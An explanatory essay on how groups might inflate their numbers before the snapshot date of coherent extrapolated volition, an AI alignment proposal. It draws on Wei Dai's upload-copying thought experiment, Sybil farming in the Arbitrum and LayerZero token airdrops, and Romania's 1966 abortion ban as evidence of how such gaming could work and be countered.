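# Raising a group's numbers before the date that fixes whose values guide an AI

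## How a head count could decide what an AI aims for

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what an extremely powerful AI should do if its builders could make it pursue any aim they chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what every living person would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it would act on the wishes they would then share.

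Counting everyone gives groups a reason to raise their numbers. A state that knew the date of the count might try to raise its total beforehand by paying for births, handing out passports or reporting people who do not exist. If minds can one day run on computers, it might also make copies of them. These are all forms of inflation, which means raising a group's counted number to increase its influence, whether the added people are real or invented.

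Nobody has scheduled a count of this kind, and CEV is a proposal. But CEV raises the question of what states and other groups would do if they expected such a rule and had time to prepare for it. Governments and parties have long fought over censuses and voter lists, which gives some evidence of how they might act.

### What a person would want if they knew more

A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, guessing that your friend would have asked for it if they had known what was there. This example comes from *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas from mathematics and AI safety.

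A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The refrigerator example involves only a missing fact. Someone determined to take revenge might need a long conversation about what revenge does to a civilisation, and someone who campaigns against green shoes might need to see how much of their campaign comes from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

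Extrapolation can go a short way or a long way, which Yudkowsky calls "distance". At a short distance, you would agree with the result as soon as somebody explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a good deal of education first, and at a long distance the result would make no sense to your present self. Extrapolating what people want for the future of humanity involves a longer distance than extrapolating a wish for lemonade. This complicates any plan to recruit like-minded people before a count, because people who agree today may disagree once the AI has extrapolated their values.

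### From one person to everyone

For CEV, the AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as the task needs. It would then estimate how their views would change if, for example, they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had another fifty years to grow up. People shape one another's views, so the model has to include that influence too.

Then the AI looks for agreement. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips (the field's stock example of a powerful machine with a worthless goal), while people still disagree about pizza toppings. In that case, according to Arbital, the AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

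The modelling need not be perfect. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. That percentage depends on who is in the population. The set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates is called the extrapolation base.

Whether the volitions would agree on much is an open question. *Positive Alignment*, a paper from May 2026, treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV cannot guide anything until the whole extrapolation problem is solved. CEV's supporters do not propose it as a first project either. Arbital recommends building a more limited AI first and agreeing on CEV for a later one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, currently writes down the character it wants, aiming for "a good, wise,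 and virtuous agent", and does not use a head count.

### Why agreement is not a majority vote

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they care more. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

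He gave no formula, but an invented example shows how this could work. Among a hundred people, sixty hold a preference with strength 1 and ten hold the opposite preference with strength 8. The totals are 60 and 80, so the ten prevail. If the larger side adds twenty-one supporters with strength 1, it wins by 81 to 80. Weighting preferences by strength means a group has to add more people to win, but adding people can still change the result.

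Under the proposal, it also takes less agreement to rule out one narrow, terrible outcome than to steer humanity into one narrow outcome. Arbital gives the example of people who care strongly about animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply everything else, so a few determined objectors should be enough to stop it. So a group that only wanted to block an outcome would need to add fewer people than a group that wanted to direct events.

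*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that follow billions of extrapolated humans under the Condorcet criterion, a standard from voting theory which requires that an option win if it beats every other option in head-to-head votes. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything. Their favourite option beats all the others, and the remaining 49% lose however strongly they feel. A bloc just short of half therefore has a very strong reason to add a few more members.

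CEV partly shares this problem. In the same 2004 essay, Yudkowsky reconsidered his rules for coherence and suggested that a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the AI's starting procedure without a compromise. He also accepted as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity, if they formed one coherent unit, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

Arbital suggests a partial remedy. The AI would separately extrapolate the volitions of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let them only approve or veto the result of extrapolating everyone's volitions. A state could then double its population and still have the result it wanted vetoed. But the veto departs from the equal say that was supposed to make CEV easy to accept.

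Small groups can gain a surprising amount under the wrong bargaining rule. In one version of a "parliament" of volitions, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while any other dictator would create a heaven worth +1. For everyone else, this lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would concede almost anything to avoid it. If the hostile group were half that size, the lottery would be worth about +0.5. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this danger, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page that it was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

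### Who is in the base, and why

Yudkowsky wanted to include all living humans partly because he thought AI programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting procedure.

He argues for a wide base with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence. They are careful and fear making a mistake, so they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position to keep him from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to obey the Qur'an or to extrapolate only Muslims would be useless, because he would refuse. He might agree to include the whole world, so by their own reasoning they should include it too.

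Arbital makes a similar point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence. In the same way, people with different values might agree to extrapolate everyone's values before they know the result. "Everyone alive" would then be a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out.

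*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes CEV as perhaps the most perfect form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and says this framing is not very useful. A reader commenting below the Arbital page objects to equal weights. A rich person might want weight to follow present influence, a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a serious objection to the claim that equal counting prevents conflict, because the people who would lose the most influence are the ones best placed to refuse to cooperate.

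The base is limited to humans, but it includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and even cryonics patients (people preserved at low temperature after legal death) if revival is possible. None of them can vote for or against an AI project. Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that the living will be present in the future the AI shapes. Relatives might be offended if these people were excluded, and exceptions would complicate a simple boundary.

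It is less clear what an infant's volition would contribute. Yudkowsky worried that an infant extrapolated in isolation might never become anything like a human adult, because the expectation of growing up is in the genes and the parents, not in the mind of a six-month-old. But a newborn would still count as one person under this rule, so a country could raise its count through births in nine months, whereas gaining voters that way usually takes about eighteen years.

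Leaving out the dead is harder to justify on principle. Some of them contributed to the project's ideas, and their volitions are probably less alien than those of any other excluded group. Arbital gives a political reason instead: the living are everyone in the current political process, and dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot complain. He could still be included later if that were right according to a supermajority of living people's volitions.

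Arbital's case against including other animals rests mainly on the same political argument. Arbital also argues that if humans ought to give animals a say, extrapolated humans will work that out, whereas including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things. But Arbital concedes that the same reasoning would let the builders extrapolate only themselves and trust their extrapolated selves to care about everyone else. Animals differ from the people this would leave out because they don't sponsor the project or get angry when someone seems to be taking over the world.

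Moret objects to this exclusion in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* and sets out a "sentientist" version of CEV. If every creature counted equally, this wider base would be harder to protect from inflated numbers, because farms can multiply animals much faster than states can multiply citizens.

### The missing date

Yudkowsky describes the base as "humanity's billions as they exist today". Arbital refers to "currently existing humans" and "the people who are still alive". Neither text specifies a date. Yudkowsky wrote of six billion people, and more than eight billion are alive now, so "today" presumably means some later day, perhaps the day the builders agree on the aim or the day they start the AI. The snapshot date is whichever date fixes who belongs to the base.

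The gap would matter little if the AI arrived without warning. But one advantage claimed for CEV on Arbital is that people can agree on it now and others can carry it out later, with an AI they develop. This leaves time between the announcement of the rule and the count. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has remarked that the set of living humans can be manipulated. Wei Dai's imagined villain, who copies himself into the population, is an extreme example.

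Counting everyone equally removes one motive to fight, since whoever writes the code gets the same share as everyone else. But anyone who can change how many people are on their side still has a motive to do so.

### Counting people or counting states

The strength of that motive depends on how the count turns into influence. Under per-person weighting, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), each individual counts once and directly, whatever their nationality. A state gains nothing by granting someone citizenship, because that person was already counted. It also gains nothing by inventing names on a census, provided the AI checks that a real person is behind each one.

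Under per-state weighting, each state's influence is proportional to its counted population. Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the Arbital page proposes this, but governments might well prefer it if they negotiated the arrangement, since many already divide seats and money by population.

In a hypothetical world of 1,000 people, 100 are citizens of state A. If A naturalises fifty foreigners, who give up their old citizenship, its share under per-state weighting rises from 10% to 15%. Under per-person weighting nothing changes, because the same 1,000 people are counted. If A's families have fifty more babies instead, its citizens make up 150 of 1,050 people, or about 14.3%, under either rule. Under per-person weighting those babies help A's cause only if their extrapolated volitions support it, whereas under per-state weighting A's government gets the larger share whatever the babies would have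 wanted. Fifty undetected false entries on a census return would increase A's per-state share by the same amount as the births.

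## Copies made before the count: a thought experiment and the token giveaways

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a very short story on the discussion site LessWrong, is set in 2045, a week before the Singularity Institute is due to start CEV. A rival called Dr. Evil has lost the race to build a powerful AI. He can scan brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads, but they think too slowly to help him catch up.

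He decides to win the count instead, assuming an uploaded human is still human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, everyone else would be a tiny minority. But he only has room to store a few hundred uploads.

Dr. Evil gets around this with compression. A trillion identical files take up little more space than one, because the computer can store the file once and note how often it repeats. But an AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so they compress well enough for a trillion of them to barely fit.

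About seven billion people were alive when Wei Dai wrote the story. They would make up 7 billion of 1,007 billion minds, or 0.7%, if Dr. Evil made a trillion copies. Today's eight billion would make up 0.8%. But Dr. Evil would need only slightly more than seven billion copies to win a majority vote.

The copies would barely differ from one another. If the archive has room for 300 uploads, storing the first in full leaves 299 spaces for the differences among a trillion copies, so each can differ from the original by about one part in three billion. Making a trillion copies in a week also requires making 1.7 million every second. If his computers were slow, Dr. Evil would probably have to write a made-up memory into each file, since he couldn't run that many minds long enough for them to have experiences.

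### Whether the copies would support him

Copies are much less likely than recruits to abandon the group's values under extrapolation, because they start with nearly the same minds as the people they were copied from and should end up with nearly the same values. Value transmission, the degree to which added people share the group's values after extrapolation, would be close to perfect.

Several readers objected in the comments that a trillion copies who each want to rule the world would be rivals. Each copy would oppose being ruled by any other, so the remaining humans might be the largest group that agreed on anything. A commenter called JoshuaZ pointed out that the objection fails if Dr. Evil would be happy for any version of himself to rule, or if he wants to destroy the world, because all the copies could then agree.

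Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, hoped that even a very bad person would turn out to have some sympathy for others and leave them a share of the future. Wei Dai replied that people also like to see their enemies suffer, and that a little sympathy might not override this.

The same swamping could happen by accident. One reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself trillions of times so that each copy can test a different hypothesis. He plans to merge the copies when one finds the answer. If the count happened before then, the AI would have to decide whether he was one person or trillions. A rule against cheating wouldn't settle this, because he didn't copy himself to gain influence.

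### Counting hours of experience

Some commenters wanted to use an earlier date, punish copying or leave uploads out. Others tried to keep the copies in and change how much each counts.

A commenter called Blueberry suggested counting hours of unique experience. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, would count as one person. A copy of them that has lived one hour since being copied would count as 1/300,000 of a person.

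Blueberry then rejected this idea, arguing that ten trillion copies with one unique hour each would be enough to overwhelm everyone else. The arithmetic is wrong. Seven billion people with 300,000 hours each have 2.1 × 10¹⁵ hours between them. Ten trillion copies would add 10¹³ hours, about 0.5% of the new total. Dr. Evil would need 2.1 × 10¹⁵ copies to match humanity, 210 times as many as Blueberry thought. The trillion copies in the story would get him about 0.05%.

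So this defence is much better than its inventor believed, at least against an archive of files that nobody runs, but it is weaker against someone with a lot of computing power. Ten trillion copies that each ran for 210 hours, or just under nine days, would have as many unique hours as everyone else combined. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than brains, those 210 hours would take about 13 minutes.

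Counting hours lived would also change the balance among ordinary people, giving an eighty-year-old eighty times the weight of a one-year-old. Babies born shortly before the count would add almost nothing, which would defeat any plan to win through births. But a country with many children would also have less say than an older country of the same size.

A commenter made the related suggestion of weighting each mind by how much computing it is likely to do in the future. Files that nobody plans to run would then get no weight. But the commenter admitted that this favors people who can afford more computers.

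### Merging minds that want the same thing

Blueberry's other idea was to look at goals and ignore experiences. If two minds want exactly the same things, the AI would count them as one, however different their memories. A softer version uses a shrinking series. Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world counts in full, his first copy's identical wish counts for 1/10, the next copy's for 1/100, and so on:

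1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1 / (1 − 1/10) = 10/9

However many copies he makes, together they get at most 10/9 of a vote for that goal, so copying gains him at most a ninth of a vote.

Dr. Evil might try to evade the strict version by giving his copies different hobbies. If the AI merges only minds whose goals are all the same, preferring a different flavour of ice cream could make each copy count as a separate person. Applying the series separately to each goal prevents this, because the copies' shared wish to destroy the world would still be given less weight.

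Unfortunately, the rule would also limit every other popular wish. If a billion people want the same thing, they also get at most 10/9 of a vote, while two eccentrics with different goals get two. Commenters made this complaint about a similar rule, which would weight minds by how much they differ from one another. Tiiba compared it to an election in which each party has one vote, so that a fringe group has only slightly less influence than the Democrats. PhilGoetz worried that Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as about one person, while insane people would count heavily because they are unlike anybody else.

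This objection is decisive against the steep series, at least for CEV, which depends on finding wishes that people share.

If nearly everyone wants the AI not to turn them into paperclips, the series reduces their billions of votes to about one.

A gentler series would do less damage. If each additional supporter of a goal counted for one billionth less than the one before, the total could never exceed a billion votes. A billion like-minded people would then have about 630 million votes, and a trillion copies would have almost exactly a billion. Against seven billion people who all wanted different things, Dr. Evil would hold an eighth of the weight, which is far below 99% but still a lot for one man. A steeper series would give him less, but it would also reduce the weight of everyone who agrees with their neighbours.

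Any rule based on similarity also needs a way to measure it. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grow up together should count for slightly less than two strangers. Baughn, another commenter, asked about two nearly identical people who live on opposite sides of the world by chance.

Counting every possible human mind, rather than only existing ones, would make copying useless, since a new copy doesn't change which minds are possible. But somebody would have to define "human". Wei Dai pointed out that if the designers chose a typical human and included every mind close enough to it, they could get whatever result they liked by changing which human they chose. If they instead used the average of all existing people, Dr. Evil's copies would shift the average.

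The AI also can't safely let the people it is counting choose the rule, because the copies would take part in the choice. Nesov imagined one of them sincerely replying that it is fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe. JGWeissman proposed first extrapolating the values of a small group of moral philosophers and letting them set the weights, but another reader asked who would choose the philosophers.

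Wei Dai suspected that CEV had inherited a mistake from preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, giving each person's preferences equal weight. He wasn't looking for a narrow fix. Carl Shulman added in the comments that the same problem arises for any method that has to count people.

### Free tokens for active accounts

Nobody can upload a person yet, so there is no direct evidence of how people would behave if they could, but there is plenty of evidence of how they behave when they can open many accounts. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On most blockchains, anyone can open an account (also called a wallet or an address) at almost no cost and without giving a name.

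Blockchain projects often give free tokens to their users in what traders call an airdrop. They pick a snapshot date and share out the tokens among accounts that were active before it. People who expect an airdrop may open many accounts to collect more tokens. Traders call this farming and the duplicate accounts Sybils.

In March 2023, Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply, held one of the largest token giveaways, or airdrops. It is a good comparison because its tokens are votes. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company behind Arbitrum, told Fortune (2023) that holders would use the tokens only to govern the network.

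The Arbitrum Foundation announced on 16 March that it would distribute the tokens a week later, based on a snapshot from 6 February. The snapshot was 38 days old when the public learned of it, so accounts opened in response to the announcement could not qualify.

Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications* explains how accounts earned points. An account got one point for moving money onto the network, for example, and another for making transactions in two different months. It needed three points to qualify. The smallest reward was 625 tokens and the largest was 10,250, so a person with seventeen accounts that barely qualified could collect more than the busiest single user. People would have had much less reason to split their activity across accounts if rewards had risen strictly in proportion to activity.

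### Farming without knowing the date

Farmers began preparing accounts long before the snapshot. X-explore and WuBlockchain's *Advanced Analysis For Arbitrum Airdrop* (2023) traced a batch of 1,001 accounts that each withdrew about $4 from the exchange FTX on 3 and 4 June 2022, eight months before the snapshot. Together, the accounts later received 1.04 million tokens.

Another 2,997 accounts each withdrew about $2 from the exchange Binance in late August 2022, about $6,000 in total, and together they later received 1.83 million tokens. The tokens soon traded for a little over a dollar each, so the reward was worth roughly $2 million. With returns like these, a farmer could afford to prepare for many airdrops that never happened.

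The hope of a reward seems to be enough to attract people. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, studied nine large distributions and noted that platforms with no current airdrop also attract people who expect one later. They describe a farmer who used more than 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to qualify for tokens from the network ZKsync. Qureshi reported in *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop* that activity on LayerZero, a service that carries messages between blockchains, tripled in April 2023 after Arbitrum's airdrop. LayerZero took its own snapshot a year later.

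Money explains much of this. Messias and his co-authors found that recipients of tokens from Lido, another blockchain project, sent about 66% of those tokens to exchanges in their first transfer. A government couldn't sell its influence over an AI so easily, and might be less willing to spend money on a count that may never take place. But it could value that influence far more than any farmer values tokens.

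Keeping the date secret also left the organisers free to move it. Aurelie Barthere, an analyst at the data company Nansen who designed the distribution, explained in The Block's *Behind Arbitrum's airdrop strategy to reward real users, exclude cheats* (2023) that they first took a snapshot in late August 2022. Activity then rose so sharply that this date would have excluded many genuine newcomers, so they chose a later one. The delay probably let in more farmers too. X-explore and WuBlockchain list four suspicious batches, totalling about 3,000 accounts, from late October to mid-December. The organisers partly made up for this by doubling points earned before 31 August.

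### How Arbitrum looked for duplicates

Researchers at Offchain Labs, the company that built Arbitrum, published their method under the name *sybil detection*. They mapped payments between accounts and made a second map of only the first payment into each account and the last payment out. Someone with a thousand accounts usually has to fund them and collect the winnings afterwards, which leaves a trail of payments.

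The Louvain community detection algorithm then split the larger networks into groups of accounts that dealt mostly with one another. The researchers looked for groups of more than twenty accounts that passed money among themselves, accounts with the same funder, and accounts with very similar activity.

About 2.3 million accounts had moved money onto Arbitrum by the snapshot, according to Nansen's *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community*. The organisers removed about 135,000 as duplicates, and 625,143 accounts qualified. Most of the rest had too few points. Barthere was shocked that more than a million accounts had made all their transactions within two days.

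Nansen lists the groups that the researchers caught as excluded, whereas Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* describes collapsing each group into a single recipient. Collapsing them resembles Blueberry's plan to merge minds, but it is much easier to justify. A thousand accounts with one owner belong to one person, and an AI that could model everyone on Earth would presumably recognize that. But everybody might know exactly how many uploaded copies Dr. Evil had and still disagree about how many people to count them as.

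X-explore and WuBlockchain estimated that another 148,595 duplicate accounts escaped detection and received 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the total. If so, Arbitrum caught fewer than half of the duplicates. Many farmers had funded their accounts through exchanges, which mix customers' money and so hide where it came from. Others kept their groups below twenty accounts, or waited until after the snapshot to gather their funds in one place. X-explore had its own detection system to promote, and nobody has a definitive list to check its estimate against. But the batches of near-identical withdrawals are hard to explain unless many of the accounts shared owners.

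The farmers kept their votes because the foundation had decided not to change the allocations even if people found more duplicates, according to The Block's *Arbitrum’s long-awaited airdrop to go live next week, with self-executing DAO*.

Mistakes in the other direction, where genuine users are excluded, are harder to count. Arbitrum disqualified every account on a list of duplicates from an earlier airdrop by the project Hop. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) had already criticised other projects for reusing that list, because one can rarely be sure that an account is a duplicate without clear patterns in its activity and payments. Nansen concedes that a genuine user and a farmer can leave identical records, since the difference lies in why they made the transactions.

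Researchers who train software to find duplicates run into the same difficulty. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses data from a Binance airdrop in which 23,240 of 193,701 accounts are labeled as confirmed duplicates.

*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* treats an address as "confirmed" if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. An innocent person who never heard about the accusation would therefore be recorded as a cheat.

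### LayerZero asks farmers to confess

LayerZero promised in December 2023 to distribute a token in the first half of 2024, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero tells sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion*. People therefore had months of notice that a count was coming, but no exact date. The company took its snapshot on 1 May 2024 and disclosed it almost immediately.

DL News' *LayerZero warns sybil airdrop farmers to self-report or 'receive nothing'* reported that LayerZero's traffic fell from about 300,000 transactions on 30 April to about 150,000 a few days later. This suggests that up to half of the earlier traffic came from people seeking the tokens, although some genuine users may have left too.

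Almost six million accounts had used LayerZero by then. On 3 May the company offered farmers a deal, set out in *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024). Those who confessed within two weeks would keep 15% of their tokens, and those caught later would get nothing. A farmer who cared only about the expected payout should have confessed only if the chance of escaping was below 15%. Owners of more than 100,000 accounts came forward. Bryan Pellegrino, LayerZero's chief executive, put the number of farming accounts at roughly a million, so the owners of most of them apparently took the risk or never heard about the offer.

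Qureshi reports in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that the company first flagged more than two million accounts, then tightened its criteria to avoid accusing real users and published a list of about 800,000. Depending on the criteria, farmers ran between 13% and more than a third of all accounts.

LayerZero also paid informers 10% of the tokens that a duplicate account would have received. LayerZero's *sybil report* required them to name at least twenty accounts and to use a method with a low risk of catching real users. According to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024), the company had more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours. Some users complained that informers were knowingly making false accusations. Pellegrino paused the scheme and suggested that informers pay a deposit of about $60 with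 each report.

In the end 1.28 million accounts qualified. Daily messages fell from 348,000 on the day before the snapshot to 31,000 by 17 June, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). They returned to 300,000 by the end of that week, when the tokens came out. Pellegrino had said that further distributions would follow every twelve months, based on past activity.

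## What each way of adding people would gain, and how fast

A token farmer can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon, but a country's population grows much more slowly. Each person the country adds also increases the total, so its share grows by a smaller percentage than its population does.

Suppose a group makes up a share s of a population of N people, so that it has sN members. If it adds m people and nobody else changes their numbers, its new share is (sN + m) / (N + m). Subtracting the old share gives the gain:

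(sN + m) / (N + m) − s = m(1 − s) / (N + m)

Because of the (1 − s) factor, a large group gains less from each new member than a small one does, and a group that already includes everyone gains nothing.

### Births, passports and invented people

A country of 100 million people makes up 1.205% of a world of 8.3 billion. If it has 1.5 million births a year and doubles them for five years, it adds 7.5 million extra children and has 107.5 million people out of 8,307.5 million. This raises its share by 0.09 percentage points. At this rate, reaching 2% would take about 45 years.

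The country could instead naturalise 7.5 million foreigners, or make up 7.5 million people on its census return.

| How the country adds 7.5 million | Share under per-state weighting | Share under per-person weighting | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 1.294% | 1.294%, if the children share its values | Five years |
| Naturalisation | 1.295% | 1.205% (no change) | As long as the paperwork takes |
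| False census entries | 1.294%, if others believe them | 1.205% (no change) | One census |

Naturalisation does slightly better than births under per-state weighting because it doesn't change the world's total. The new citizens leave another state's count when they join this one. If they kept both citizenships and both states counted them, this advantage would disappear.

Governments could easily cheat a deal that relied on their own censuses by adding false entries, but an AI following CEV would have no mind to model for an invented person. Births are therefore the only one of these routes that can add to a group's weight under per-person weighting, and they are also the slowest.

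### Whether the children would take the country's side

Under per-person weighting, the gain from births depends on value transmission. Call the fraction of new people who share the country's values t. To keep the sums simple, suppose that all 100 million existing citizens share those values and nobody abroad does. The share of humanity on the country's side after the births is (sN + tm) / (N + m), and the gain is:

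m(t − s) / (N + m)

If every child agrees, t is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If half of them agree, support rises to 1.249%, about half the gain from full agreement. If none agree, support falls slightly, to 1.204%, because the children add to the population but not to the number of supporters. Support stays the same if the children are as likely to agree as the world's population as a whole.

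For a baby, t depends on how the AI fills in a life that has barely started. Yudkowsky worried about extrapolating infants in isolation. He imagined that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next, but he didn't say who would raise the child.

If the AI models a childhood with the baby's real parents, the adult might well share their religion and politics, at least before any further extrapolation. If it models the child growing up among humanity as a whole, the adult might turn out much like everyone else, and the extra births would gain the country almost nothing. The second reading fits CEV's definition better, since the definition includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". But the definition doesn't settle the question, so a government planning a baby boom couldn't be sure the extra births would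 help it.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a generation of infants could also add some weight to an objection but very little to a positive plan. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is, and a newborn's must be about as unpredictable as a human's can be. He wanted spread to weaken objections much more slowly than it weakens calls for the AI to act.

### If every country does it

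Suppose the world consists of 83 countries of 100 million people each, and each adds 7.5 million. There are now 622.5 million more people, but each country still has 1/83 of the total. In general, if every group grows by the same proportion g, a group with share s of a population N ends up with a share of (1 + g)sN / ((1 + g)N), which equals s.

If one country stayed out while the other 82 went ahead, its share would drop from 1.205% to 1.122%. So it has a reason to join even if it would prefer that nobody had started.

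This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, and each can add 10 million. Suppose also that a percentage point of influence is worth 1 to each government and that the campaign to add people costs 2.

| | B holds back | B adds 10 million |
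|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A 45.5, B 52.5 |
| **A adds 10 million** | A 52.5, B 45.5 | A 48, B 48 |

If B doesn't add people, A gets 52.5 by adding them and 50 by not adding them. If B does, A gets 48 by adding people and 45.5 by not adding them. A therefore does better by adding people in both cases, and so does B, but when both do it, each loses 2 points to its campaign and stays at half. They would stop having a reason to add people only if the campaign used up more than the 4.5 points that a country gains by acting alone.

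Yudkowsky wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He was thinking of AI programmers, who might know and trust one another, but governments would want to check that others were keeping an agreement not to inflate their populations. They could probably spot a baby boom, which takes months and fills maternity wards, but a few million false names on a census would be much harder to detect from abroad. The agreement might therefore just lead countries to falsify their censuses instead of raising births.

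### What one more person is worth

These figures assume that influence is proportional to numbers. An extra million people would then raise the share of influence held by the country of 100 million by about 0.012 percentage points, and the next million would add almost the same amount, with no threshold at which the gain suddenly jumps or stops.

Under a majority threshold, by contrast, adding 7.5 million people to a country with 1.2% of the vote achieves nothing, because the country would need 8.1 billion more people to reach half. A coalition that is d people short of half needs more than 2d new supporters, because each one also raises the number needed for a majority. So 7.5 million births can produce a majority only if the coalition starts within 3.75 million of half, a gap of 0.045% of the world's population. Persuading opponents to switch sides takes half as many people, since a convert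 adds a supporter without adding to the total.

CEV weights preferences by intensity when it looks for coherence, which makes the number of people who hold a preference less important. Suppose 100 million existing citizens hold a preference with strength 8, and their 7.5 million new children hold it with strength 1. The children add 7.5% to the number of supporters but only 0.9% to the preference's total weight. Under the "parliamentary model" that Arbital describes, a delegate can also use much of its limited influence on the one decision it cares about most. A group could then gain more influence over that decision without adding members, by giving up influence over everything else.

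Adding people who want to hurt others is most dangerous when bargaining starts from a random dictator. With the earlier values of −100 for hell and +1 for heaven, the lottery is worth 1 − 101p to everyone else, where p is the hostile group's share of the population. That value is zero when p is 1/101, or about 0.99%. With a hostile group of 80 million, just below that share, the lottery is worth +0.03. If the group adds 7.5 million people who share its wishes, the value drops to −0.06, and the rest of humanity would rather make concessions than face the lottery. Near this point, one more hostile person changes the value about a hundred times as much as one more friendly person.

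Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) explains why the threat works even though nobody draws lots. In this version of the parliament, delegates must negotiate as if chance will settle the vote, so a few fanatics who want to punish all heretics as harshly as possible can offer to accept a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates will agree to it to avoid the small chance of the worst one. Arbital notes that the problem comes from people who really prefer these outcomes, so a government couldn't get the same power by telling its citizens to bluff.

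Dropping the lottery isn't a good answer because, as Cederborg points out, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore a preference about a particular person unless the preference comes from concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI considering it. Adding fanatics would then not increase the threat, though it would still give them more say over everything else.

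### Romania's attempt to force births

Romania shows how quickly a government can raise births through brutal coercion, though its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted future workers and had no vote to win. In the mid-1960s, abortion was legal there, modern contraceptives were hard to get, and there were about four abortions for every live birth. In October 1966, Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion with a few exceptions, including for women over 45, women with at least four children, and pregnancies that resulted from rape or threatened the woman's life.

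After Romania banned abortion, live births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, according to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, a text from the US Library of Congress. *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior* (Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches, 2019) dates the jump to June 1967, six months after the ban took effect on 1 December. Births rose that soon because women who were already up to three months pregnant could no longer end their pregnancies. A government would therefore need at least about six months to produce extra babies this way, and nine if the policy relies on new conceptions.

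The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had them at the rates seen in a given year. Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, put Romania's rate at 1.9 just before the decree and 3.6 in 1967–1968. Hjalmarsson and her colleagues give a peak of 3.9. The rate then fell to 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s, as women found illegal abortions and contraceptives that had been smuggled in.

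The state responded by raising taxes on childless people over 25. In the 1980s it also ordered monthly gynaecological examinations for women of childbearing age and sent "demographic command units" to examine them at work. The birth rate rose only from 14.3 per 1,000 people in 1983 to 16 in 1985, a smaller rise than when coercion had taken families by surprise.

The decree killed many women. Horga and colleagues report that maternal mortality rose from 85 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, and that unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169. The rate halved within a year of the ban's repeal. People often say that unsafe abortions killed about 10,000 Romanian women in this period. Hannah Ritchie couldn't find a solid original source for that number for Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026), so she multiplied the births in those years by a typical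 death rate and got about 9,500.

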